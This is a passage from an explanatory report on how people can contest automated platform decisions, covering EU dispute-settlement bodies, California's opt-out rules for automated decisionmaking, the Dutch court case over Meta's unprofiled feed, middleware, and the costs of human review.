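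The centre asks platforms for the last post that broke the rules, and says they often reply that they can't find it or send something useless, such as the user's profile text. Platforms may sometimes be unwilling to help. But when software closes an account for looking like a bot, there may be no offending post, only a pattern of logins and messages. If so, in cases like Farah's the centre would need to ask for the data behind the score instead of a post.

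Farah would therefore probably wait about two months (the centre's average was 65 days) and win by default. The network could still leave her account closed. The centre says it hears from frustrated users like her every week.

Appeals Centre Europe's newest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026 and overlap with the earlier ones by six months. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives a total of 43,000 disputes, with platforms losing 74% of the cases the centre could examine. It could examine nearly 5,000, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Just over 1,000 of these were reports of scams, which the centre had only recently begun to accept. Without them the rate would still be about 71%, so they explain only a little of the rise from 59%. The centre says Meta now sends material about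 suspensions somewhat more often, but that users of all the platforms often still can't get a meaningful result.

### Whether platforms follow the rulings

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each ruling. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in its 2025 cases, the content ended up as User Rights had recommended almost 90% of the time at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in the system's success. But the same body measured all these platforms, so a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

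User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. Like the Dublin centre, it often had nothing to examine. It lacked enough information in 66% of the disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, and it decided nearly all of these for the user.

About 36% of User Rights' completed cases ended early because the platform corrected its own decision after User Rights contacted it. This happened in more than half of cases at one platform and in about 2% at another. An outside body can therefore help someone without issuing a ruling, if the platform is willing to look again.

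Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that rulings still matter when platforms ignore them, because together they reveal patterns, such as hate speech in a particular language that moderation keeps missing. Hughes runs the Dublin centre and so has an interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, since the DSA requires the largest platforms to address systemic risks and lists following such rulings as one way to do so. This could eventually help users in general, but it would not get Farah's shop reopened.

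### Who pays for the outside bodies

Users currently pay nothing at any of the eleven certified bodies, and platforms bear the costs even when they win. Sullivan and colleagues trace the idea for this system to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which people played a game that imitated content moderation. Platforms in the game made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outsider. But those users paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and the platform had to obey the ruling. Lawmakers changed both conditions, so the experiment is weak evidence for the system they adopted.

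The DSA allows a small fee, but users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges will lose users to one that doesn't. The Dublin centre announced a €5 fee but never collected it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues, who draw on their work with an industry group that includes platforms, think free disputes encourage quantity over quality. A refundable fee would discourage weak cases more than strong ones. With a fee of €10, someone with a 60% chance of winning would lose €4 on average, while someone with a 5% chance would lose €9.50. But the fee would also discourage people who have a good case but little money, or who doubt that anyone will listen. And refunds would do little to separate good cases from bad as long as users win most disputes by default.

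The Dublin centre sided with the platforms in 41% of the cases it could examine, so there is no obvious sign that competing for users leads it to favour them.

### Objections from the platforms and from Washington

Platforms have some good reasons to be cautious about sharing data with outside bodies, which may need private messages or information about other people to examine a suspension. In October 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the Dublin centre hadn't put the necessary privacy safeguards in place (Black Belt News Network, 2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, but Google sent only two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September 2026. Privacy concerns are unlikely to fully explain this, unless the agreement failed to address them.

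People also abuse the complaint systems. Article 23 of the DSA lets a platform stop handling complaints from someone who keeps filing obviously unfounded ones. Platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of those. YouTube may receive an unusual number of unfounded complaints, or it may be quick to label complaints unfounded. Outsiders can't tell which, because only YouTube's own staff have seen the complaints.

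If an employee spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints, the work would take about 3.8 million hours, or some 4,300 people working full time for half a year. This is expensive, but companies of this size can afford it between them. Ten times as many complaints would be harder to afford, and that increase is quite possible because AI can draft a complaint in seconds.

American politicians object to the DSA for another reason. In July 2025, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report arguing that the law makes platforms censor lawful speech around the world. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

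Appeals have mostly worked against censorship, because users have used them to get platforms to reverse tens of millions of decisions about their content and accounts. The critics have a better case against the outside bodies. Among the disputes it could examine, the Dublin centre ruled about 1,350 times that a platform should have removed a post and only about 300 times that it shouldn't have. These rulings put some pressure on platforms to remove more, but not much, because the centre applies the platforms' own rules and can't count on them to follow its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in three campaign groups' cases about hateful posts, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had implemented.

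### An appeal with nowhere to explain

In proceedings opened in April 2024, the European Commission made a preliminary finding in October 2025 that people appealing on Facebook or Instagram could ask Meta to review a decision but couldn't explain why it was wrong or attach evidence, such as a document proving that a page was theirs. Meta's reversals in the early Digital Services Act figures therefore came largely from reviewing the same material again, which does little to help someone whose file contains errors.

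On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Meta avoids a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission told netzpolitik.org, a German news site, that ending this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant. The Commission has no other open proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint system, though it could start new ones. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, also quotes Martha Dimitratou, whose group Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. She wants to know who will review the new attachments, how much of that work software will do, and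 how quickly Meta must undo a wrongful suspension. These questions matter because a photograph of Farah's stock won't help her if the same model that flagged her account reviews it and gives the same result.

The outside bodies also work differently in practice than on paper. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information, fees and whether platforms carry out the rulings. Platforms, regulators and the bodies are still negotiating common standards.

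### Suspended where no such law exists

In 2025, tens of thousands of people around the world complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Instagram and Facebook accounts. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 of them contacted the broadcaster. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and some feared that it had reported them to the police.

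Meta shut a 21-year-old woman in Austin, Texas, out of her account without telling her which post had broken the rules. She could only guess that its software had reacted to pictures of her and another 21-year-old in bikinis. US federal law gave her no general right to a reason, an appeal or an outside review. CTV News reports that she and another person in the BBC's coverage got their accounts back only after the BBC asked Meta's press office about them. Press inquiries can evidently get accounts restored, but no newsroom can make them for tens of thousands of people.

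Others tried to pay to reach a human reviewer, which often required a Meta Verified subscription, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider one. In July, it removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children. If 2% of those removals were mistakes, 12,700 people would have been in the Texan woman's position.

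A woman in Lyon with the same problem would have had the right to be told which rule she had broken, to complain for free without software alone deciding the outcome, and to take her case to an outside body. This is clearly better than relying on the BBC to get involved, but nobody seems to have measured whether Europeans got their accounts back more often. She also couldn't have used the Dublin centre if Meta had treated her photos as child sexual abuse material, because the centre doesn't handle such cases. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September 2026, does accept suspensions that a platform bases on illegal content.

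## Opting out of automated decisions and personalised feeds

Farah could complain only after the network had suspended her account. Someone who opts out acts beforehand and keeps the service. For example, a courier opts out if she tells a delivery app in advance that only a person may suspend her, and she still receives orders. Deleting the app would mean leaving the service, and asking for a review after a suspension would be an appeal.

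Some opt-outs replace the software with a person, while others only stop it from using a profile. If a reader switches her feed to newest-first, software still orders the posts but no longer predicts what will hold her attention.

Opting out suits people who object to profiling even when it benefits them. It is less useful for avoiding mistakes, because people have to suspect beforehand that the software will get their case wrong. Dana had no reason to opt out, since she didn't know about the error in her file.

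### California's opt-out from significant decisions

From 1 January 2027, businesses that let software make significant decisions about Californians must generally let those people opt out. The rules apply only where no human is meaningfully involved (CPPA, the state's privacy regulator, 2026). They also exempt smaller businesses. A business is covered if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing data (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

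Suppose Grace applies online for a car loan. The lender must show her a notice no later than when it collects the data it plans to give its software. The notice must state the specific decision the software will make, the kinds of data that affect the result, and how the lender would decide if she opted out. The lender can leave out trade secrets and anything that would help fraudsters.

The notice must include a link with a clear title, such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology", and the lender must offer at least one other way to opt out, such as a phone number. A cookie banner isn't enough. Grace doesn't need to create an account or go through a formal identity check. The lender may let her choose among several uses of software, but one option must be to refuse them all.

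If Grace opts out before the lender starts processing her data, its software must not process it. If she opts out later, the lender has 15 business days to stop and must tell its suppliers to stop too. It then has to wait a year before asking her to reconsider, and it must not retaliate against her. But the opt-out rule doesn't require the lender to redo a decision it has already made. If Grace ignores the notice and only thinks about opting out after the software rejects her application, opting out won't get her this loan.

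The lender can also avoid offering an opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider whatever Grace sends and have the authority to change the decision. For some decisions about work and education, businesses have a further exception:

| Decision made by software | When the business need not offer an opt-out |
|---|---|
| Refusing a loan, a home or healthcare | It offers a human appeal |
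| Suspending or dismissing a worker | It offers a human appeal |
| Hiring a worker or admitting a student | It offers a human appeal, or it uses the software only to assess ability |
| Assigning work or setting pay | It offers a human appeal, or it uses the software only for that purpose |

The exceptions in the last two rows apply only if the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer whose software rejected everyone over 55 couldn't rely on them. The business must name the exception in its notice, but it doesn't have to show applicants any evidence that the software works. A courier usually can't opt out of having an app assign her orders and set her pay, the automated decisions she faces most often.

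### Whether an appeal is a fair substitute

The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and many will presumably choose the appeal. A lender that offers an opt-out needs a second way to decide applications from start to finish, while one that offers an appeal needs staff only to review the refusals that applicants contest.

For someone who just wants the loan, the appeal may well be better. Suppose the lender's software wrongly refuses 5% of the applicants who deserve a loan, and its loan officers wrongly refuse 10%. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrongful refusals that applicants appeal. A deserving applicant who opts out has a 10% chance of ending up without a loan. If she lets the software decide and appeals a refusal, her chance is 40% of 5%, or 2%. In general, if the software wrongly refuses a share $s$ of deserving applicants, officers wrongly refuse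 a share $h$, and the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the wrongful refusals, opting out is safer only when

$$h < s\,m$$

The appeal has this advantage because it gives her two chances. But she has to use the second one herself, and a business normally has 45 days to answer, which it can extend to 90. By then somebody else may have rented the flat she wanted. The appeal also doesn't help a person who objects to profiling, because the software has already assessed her by the time she can appeal.

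Californians can opt out of the sale and sharing of their data at every website at once by having their browser send a signal such as Global Privacy Control. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the signal would override any permission a user had separately given one business to sell her data. CalPrivacy (2026), as the agency now calls itself, opened the proposal to public comment on 4 December 2026. The rules on automated decisions provide no similar signal, so someone who applies to ten lenders has to find and use a separate opt-out link for each.

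### The right to a feed without profiling

In the EU, Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the feed. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) points out that Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer any such choice.

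Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires only the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. This option could be a chronological feed or a list of the day's most popular videos, for example, and platforms don't have to make it the default. Article 25 forbids designs that manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

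The right to opt out of a personalised feed belongs to the person reading it. A video maker whose posts have stopped appearing can change her own feed, but she can't opt out of the ranking that decides who sees her posts.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta offered a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, Meta hid it behind a logo, and users who switched to it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The next time they opened the app, it showed them the profiled feed again.

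Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to change the design and, when talks failed, sued in Amsterdam that September. It used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands was holding a parliamentary election on 29 October.

The court ruled against Meta on 2 October. It reasoned that a user who has deliberately chosen a feed doesn't revoke that choice by moving to another part of the app or closing it. Making her choose again each time causes "choice fatigue", which the court considered contrary to Article 25. It also found the option too hard to reach on Facebook's home page, in the short-video sections of both services and on Instagram's home page on Android phones. Meta had two weeks to fix these problems for Dutch users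 or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, Meta resisted by arguing both that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta intended not to comply at all. This inference is a bit hasty, since lawyers often make arguments that don't fit together, but accepting both would have left the order with no effect. Meta ended up making most of the changes in about three months, far less time than it had estimated.

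Those three months still included the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta says it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, except for about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March while it fixed technical faults. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), Dutch users can now switch permanently to a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first.

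Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta stopped disputing in that case that it had broken the DSA, though it plans to argue the point later in full proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), which had also ruled against Uber in 2023, upheld the order. It raised the maximum penalty to €10 million because Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The new maximum is still small for Meta, which takes in that much in about half an hour.

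Bits of Freedom didn't win everything. It complained that on iPhones the only sign of the alternative feed was a small arrow beside the words "For You", but the court thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. The court also didn't decide whether Meta may remove functions from people who switch, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim about that.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the old design back, which people elsewhere in the EU still have. Meta says the matter is for the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts, but the Commission hasn't explained what Article 27 requires of a design. In the meantime, someone has to check that Meta obeys the court orders. Bits of Freedom writes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) that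 it had never used Meta's platforms as much as in the preceding months, because it wanted to know whether Meta was complying.

### The complaint against YouTube

EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the group sent to the Belgian regulator in March, describes a more obscure option on YouTube, where users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their watch history. This takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the steps mentions recommendations without profiling.

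A user who gets through these steps finds a blank home page with a prompt to turn the history back on. Turning it back on takes two clicks. While it is off, she gets recommendations only beside a video she is watching.

Article 38 requires an option without profiling for each recommender system. A blank home page recommends nothing, so it doesn't seem to meet this requirement, though YouTube could reply that it involves no profiling. EDRi also seems right that YouTube doesn't need to combine the two settings, since it could keep someone's watch history without using it to recommend videos. EDRi points to LinkedIn, where users can choose "Most recent first" at the top of the feed and the choice lasts.

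### How many people use these options

Platforms rarely publish how many people choose a feed that doesn't use profiling. Even the European Commission lacks good data on this. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch feeds.

Surveys measure people's intentions to opt out. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* reports that about 20% of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, with Germans particularly willing. Saying so in a survey takes much less effort than finding the setting. People also need to know there is something to opt out of. The paper cites earlier studies in which fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the US knew that software selected what they saw.

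On X, formerly Twitter, the chronological feed is in a tab next to the personalised one. When researchers recruited about 5,000 active American users for an experiment described below, roughly a quarter were using the chronological feed. The participants came from a survey panel, so they may not be typical.

Lawsuits in the United States have produced better figures, although for safety tools and not for feeds. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, went through company documents from cases about harm to children and found that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the tools that Meta and TikTok offered to protect them. For TikTok, a plaintiffs' expert gave these figures for the year to January 2025:

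| TikTok tool | How it is set | Share of users with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Daily screen-time reminder | On by default since 2023 | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | User must turn it on | About 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | User must turn it on | 0.7–1.8% |

Most of the documents became public through the plaintiffs' filings, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. TikTok told EU regulators that 2.6 million users were filtering out hashtags or keywords in March 2025, which is also under 2% of its more than 150 million monthly users in the EU.

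### Preference or design

The companies can argue that few people switch because most like what they have. Personalised feeds show users videos they would never have looked for, and someone who follows only a few accounts would quickly run out of posts without them. Lack of awareness doesn't fully explain the low figures. TikTok found that 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools. Even if everyone who turned on breaks came from that group, only about 4% of the group turned them on.

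Critics reply that the companies design the options so that people won't use them. In the same documents, between 20% and 59% of TikTok users said they wanted more tools to manage their time, yet an expert counted seven steps to change the settings. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's managers initially accepted new screen-time tools only if the tools reduced use by no more than 5%, or about 12 minutes a day for teenagers who spend four hours on the app.

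Low use of an opt-out doesn't by itself show that few people want it. Suppose 20% of users want a feed without profiling, but switching takes seven steps and a fifth of those still trying give up at each one. Then $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of those who want the feed get it, which is about 4% of all users. The usage figure would be the same if only 4% of users wanted the feed and all of them could get it with one tap.

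The 77–91% in the table mainly shows that people leave settings alone, and it doesn't measure what teenagers want either. A tool can also be on without doing much. According to one internal study, 91% of people shown TikTok's "take a break" videos watched less than five seconds of them.

The design clearly matters a lot, but nobody outside the companies knows how many people would choose an unprofiled feed if it were as easy to get as a profiled one. The Dutch ruling has created a good test, because Dutch users have had a lasting choice since January 2026 that Belgian users don't have. Meta could compare how many people in each country use the chronological feed, but it hasn't published the numbers.

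### What changes for people who switch

In the largest experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta, moved a random half of more than 40,000 consenting users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political opinions, knowledge and hostility to the other party didn't measurably change.

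A newest-first feed can contain more politics because accounts that post more often take up more of it. If someone follows 100 friends who each post once a day and two news sites that each post 50 times a day, half of her feed comes from the two sites.

The experiment can't show what would happen if everybody switched, because other people kept writing posts for the profiled feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the participants who kept the profiled feed saw less of it than usual.

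Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, had 806 Twitter (now X) users rate posts that the platform's software had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the software's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users liked the software's picks slightly better overall but didn't prefer its political ones, which is some evidence for both sides of the argument about defaults.

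*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 X users. The researchers randomly assigned them to the personalised or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the personalised feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some questions. For example, they became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. People who moved the other way didn't shift back.

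The likely reason is that the personalised feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after switching. Opting out of profiling therefore doesn't undo its earlier effects. Someone who switches after five years gets a chronological feed of accounts that the software helped her choose. The result may not hold for other platforms, or for X today, because companies often change how they rank posts.

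A feed can also drop profiling without becoming chronological. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied an Indian app similar to TikTok that showed randomly chosen posts to a large group of its users. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, mostly because the people who liked such posts used the app less. But those people engaged more with the toxic posts they still found, and a survey suggested that some went to other platforms. The people whose feeds worry regulators most may therefore benefit least from an alternative.

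### Letting someone else rank the feed

Under Article 38, the platform still designs both the profiled feed and the alternative. In 2020, a Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users hand the ranking to an independent company. The group called this middleware because the company's software would sit between the platform and the user, where it would order, label or hide posts. The platform would still store the posts and run the accounts. A user might choose a ranking by a newspaper, a church or a university, and could switch at any time without losing her friends on the platform.

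The group feared that a few companies could use their power over political debate to sway an election, whether or not they had ever tried. This fear resembles Pettit's worry about a master who happens to be kind. The group preferred spreading this power among many companies to giving it to the government. Middleware would also partly meet Lazar's demand that platforms justify why they should be the ones to govern what people see.

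Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, likes the idea but described several unsolved problems in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), the hardest of which is privacy. To rank Grace's feed, a middleware company has to read what her friends post, including posts meant only for friends. Her feed will have gaps if each friend must agree first, but if nobody asks them, the arrangement resembles the one that let the consultancy Cambridge Analytica get data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the quiz app that collected it.

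Keller also asked who would pay for middleware. Large platforms employ thousands of people to judge posts in dozens of languages, and every middleware company would have to repeat that work or rely on the platform's judgments. A middleware company funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling, and many people wouldn't buy a subscription. A platform is also unlikely to share its revenue with a competitor for its users' attention unless a law requires it to.

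Bluesky, a much smaller social network, has had a version of middleware since 2023. Anyone can run a custom feed, which receives the network's public posts and returns an ordered list of them for the Bluesky app to display. People have made tens of thousands of these feeds, on subjects from birdwatching to a single city's news. Bluesky avoids most of the privacy problem because its posts are public, but that wouldn't work for private Instagram accounts. It also hasn't settled how to fund the feeds, since hobbyists run many of them for free.

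*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025, *Science*) showed that outsiders can rerank a large platform's feed without its help. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign and had them install a browser extension. As X loaded, the extension sent the posts to a large language model, which picked out those expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. After ten days, participants felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale if the posts had been moved down, and about two points colder if they had been moved up. The change is small, but the researchers compare it to about three years of the usual trend in the United States.

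Language models also weaken Keller's objection about cost. If classifying a post costs a hundredth of a cent and a user sees 300 posts a day, classification costs about $11 a year for that user. The company could also reuse the result for a public post for everyone who sees it.

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media through phone apps that outsiders can't modify in this way. Platforms can also act against such tools. In 2021, Facebook permanently banned Louis Barclay, a British developer, over an extension that emptied people's feeds by unfollowing everyone. Without a law that protects middleware, a company whose business depends on reranking a platform's feed could lose access at any time.

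## What it takes to make an alternative real

A legal right to an alternative can still be useless. Farah could win an outside ruling that the network then ignores, and Dutch users had a feed without profiling but lost it when they closed the app. A right like that mostly helps the company, which can point to it when somebody complains.

An alternative to an automated decision is real if the person affected:

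1. knows about it;
2. can reach it;
3. gets an answer while it still matters;
4. gets a decision about as good as the software's, or better;
5. suffers no penalty for using it; and
6. can end up with a different result.

An alternative that meets five of these conditions can still fail completely if it doesn't meet the other one. A skilled reviewer with full authority can't help someone who doesn't know the reviewer exists. Americans with health insurance have had a right to appeal for years but rarely use it. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for in-network treatment in plans sold on the federal marketplace. Patients appealed about 0.3% of them, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in a thousand. Many of the denials were presumably correct or concerned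 paperwork. But in a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured people believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Quality needs its own condition because a human decision can be better than the software's and still be bad. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. According to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, about 85% of the 40,195 claims that the software labelled fraudulent were not. When officials worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. That was much better for claimants, but still a bad way to decide who had committed fraud.

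The last condition doesn't mean that everyone who asks should win, only that the reviewer can change a wrong decision and sometimes does.

A slow appeal is better than none, and most of the conditions are matters of degree. One could therefore object that the test is too strict, but its purpose is to decide when a company or agency can defend an automated decision by saying that people had an alternative. A six-month appeal is a fairly good defence for removing a holiday photo but a very poor one for stopping someone's income.

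### A job applicant, a courier and a benefits claimant

Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and the employer will interview ten. Hana and 19 others decline AI screening, so a recruiter reads their applications. If the recruiter reads them after the software has filled all ten places, Hana has no chance of an interview, however carefully her application is read. But reserving one of the ten places for the 20 would favor them too much. Each would have a 5% chance on average, against less than 2% for everyone else, and people would soon decline the screening just to improve their odds.

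It would be fairer for the recruiter to compare the best of the 20 with the software's shortlist, without seeing who declined, before inviting anyone. This might take a few hours. But under California's rules, an employer whose software only assesses ability may not have to offer Hana any alternative.

Idris delivers meals and earns $700 a week until software suspends him. His main problem is the wait for a review. The EU's directive on platform work gives a platform two weeks to answer a review request, which would cost him $1,400 even if he won, unless the platform repaid his lost earnings. A comment on Colorado's draft rules, published by Contestability, calls for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. A platform that suspects Idris of faking deliveries could let him keep working and withhold payment only for the disputed orders. If a customer has accused him of assault,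 the platform has a good reason to suspend him before the review.

Idris also needs a standard by which a reviewer can find the platform's decision wrong. From January 2027, New York City will enforce a ban on deactivating app-based delivery workers without just cause or a genuine economic reason, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Without a rule like this, a reviewer could accept every fact in his appeal and still reject it because the platform may close any account it likes.

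Joan has no smartphone, and the agency that pays her benefit wants her to confirm her identity in an app. She first needs another way to do this, such as by phone or at an office. But if the agency handles online claims in five days and paper ones in six weeks, she goes without her benefit for over a month longer because she doesn't own a smartphone.

India's Supreme Court heard from acid attack survivors who couldn't pass identity checks that required them to blink at a camera. In April 2025, it ordered the government and the central bank to provide other ways to verify identity (Thomas, 2025, *Digital access intrinsic to right to life, SC rules*).

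### What it costs

The platform with 10 million accounts has 147,000 flagged ones to review. At three minutes each, that takes 7,350 hours, or a month's work for about 45 people. At 15 minutes it takes 36,750 hours, or a month's work for about 225. Here is the cost if an hour of a reviewer's time costs the platform $30, and if half the honest users and a tenth of the fraudsters would ask for a review:

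| Accounts reviewed | 3 minutes each | 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 147,000 | $220,500 | $1,102,500 |
| Only the 54,500 whose owners ask | $81,750 | $408,750 |

Even the most expensive option comes to 11 cents for each account on the platform. Whether the longer review is worth it depends on how many more mistakes it corrects. Suppose the platform reviews every flagged account, and a three-minute review restores 30% of the honest users while a 15-minute review restores 60%. The longer review would then restore 29,850 more honest users for an extra $882,000, or about $30 each. That is a low price for restoring an account that a courier needs for work, but a rather high one for an account that somebody opens twice a year.

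The company pays at first, but it will probably pass most of the cost on to its users. A service that charges users can add 11 cents to its prices. A free service has to take the money out of its advertising income. If it flags 147,000 accounts every month, the cost rises to about $1.30 per account a year. A company that earns $50 a year from each user could easily afford this, but one that earns $2 couldn't.

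Small firms can afford reviews more easily than live contact. A forum with 10,000 accounts and the same detector would have 147 flags, which would take 37 hours to review at 15 minutes each. But if the law required the forum to staff a phone line for 50 hours a week, that would cost $78,000 a year however few people called. So it makes sense to ask small firms for a written answer within days, and to require only large companies to have somebody answer the phone.

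AI can shorten each review by collecting the documents and summarising the user's explanation. If this cut a 15-minute review to five minutes without making it worse, reviewing every flagged account would take 12,250 hours. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), Mello, Trotsyuk and Djiberou Mahamadou think AI could save a lot of work by approving clear cases, but warn that it could reinforce patterns of unjust denials.

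The savings can also make the human channel worse. If 10,000 people a year use that $78,000 phone line, each costs the company $7.80. If a chatbot takes over nine-tenths of them, each remaining caller costs $78, and a manager will want to cut staff. Waits then grow, more people give up, and the low number of callers looks like a reason to cut further. Many support teams try to raise their "deflection rate", the share of enquiries that never reach an employee. Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* points out that this rate also rises when a customer gives up. To check whether its human channel still works, a company should therefore count how many people give up before getting an answer.

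### What opting out reveals

Companies may suspect people who opt out of automated decisions, sometimes with reason. Suppose 10% of the platform's 50,000 fraudsters and 2% of its 9.95 million honest users ask for a person to decide instead. Of the 204,000 people who opt out, 5,000, or about 2.5%, are fraudsters, five times the usual rate of 0.5%. A fraud model given data on who opted out would therefore rate them as riskier. But more than 97% of them are honest, so nearly all the extra suspicion would fall on innocent people. The company can avoid this by keeping the choice out of the model's data.

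Insurance has a harder problem called adverse selection, in which the people who choose an offer tend to be the ones who cost the company most. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of drivers who cost it $400, $1,000 and $1,600 a year, and can tell them apart only by tracking how they drive. If it tracks nobody, everyone pays $1,000.

Now suppose the insurer lets people choose whether to be tracked. The safest drivers accept tracking to get the $400 price. The remaining drivers cost $1,300 on average, so the middle group accepts tracking too, and the price for refusing rises to $1,600. A safe driver who dislikes tracking now pays four times what she costs, although nobody meant to punish her.

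A law could cap the price for drivers who refuse tracking at $1,000. But then the riskiest drivers would all refuse, and the insurer would have to recover the $600 it lost on each of them from its other customers. A law could also forbid tracking, which would protect the safe driver's privacy but cost her $600 a year. When a company's price depends on the data, somebody has to pay for the opt-out, and lawmakers should decide openly who pays.

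The problem is smaller if opting out means that a person makes the decision using the same information. A loan officer who reads Grace's payslips and bank statements may learn almost as much about her as the software would have, so the lender has little reason to charge her more. An applicant who wants to withhold the payslips as well is asking the lender to take a bigger risk.

### Bad-faith appeals and tiny decisions

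Fraudsters appeal too, and AI has made appeals much cheaper to write. Suppose a restored account is worth $20 to a spammer, and reviewers wrongly grant one in ten spammers' appeals. Each appeal is then worth $2 on average. Few spammers would spend ten minutes writing an appeal for $2, but if AI writes each one for a cent, 1,000 appeals cost $10 and bring in about $2,000.

The platform can respond by requiring something that is easy to do once but hard to do a thousand times, such as passing an identity check for each appeal. This would stop many spammers, but also some honest people, including those who can't pass a camera check and dissidents who can't safely give their names. A small refundable fee would similarly deter people with little money. The best protection is probably to make these checks stricter only for people who file many appeals, and to offer an alternative to the check itself.

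Some decisions are too small and numerous for anyone to offer an alternative for each one. If an email service filters out a billion messages a day, having people review each one for five seconds would take about 1.4 million hours a day, the full-time work of about 174,000 people. Notifying every sender would also show spammers which wording gets through.

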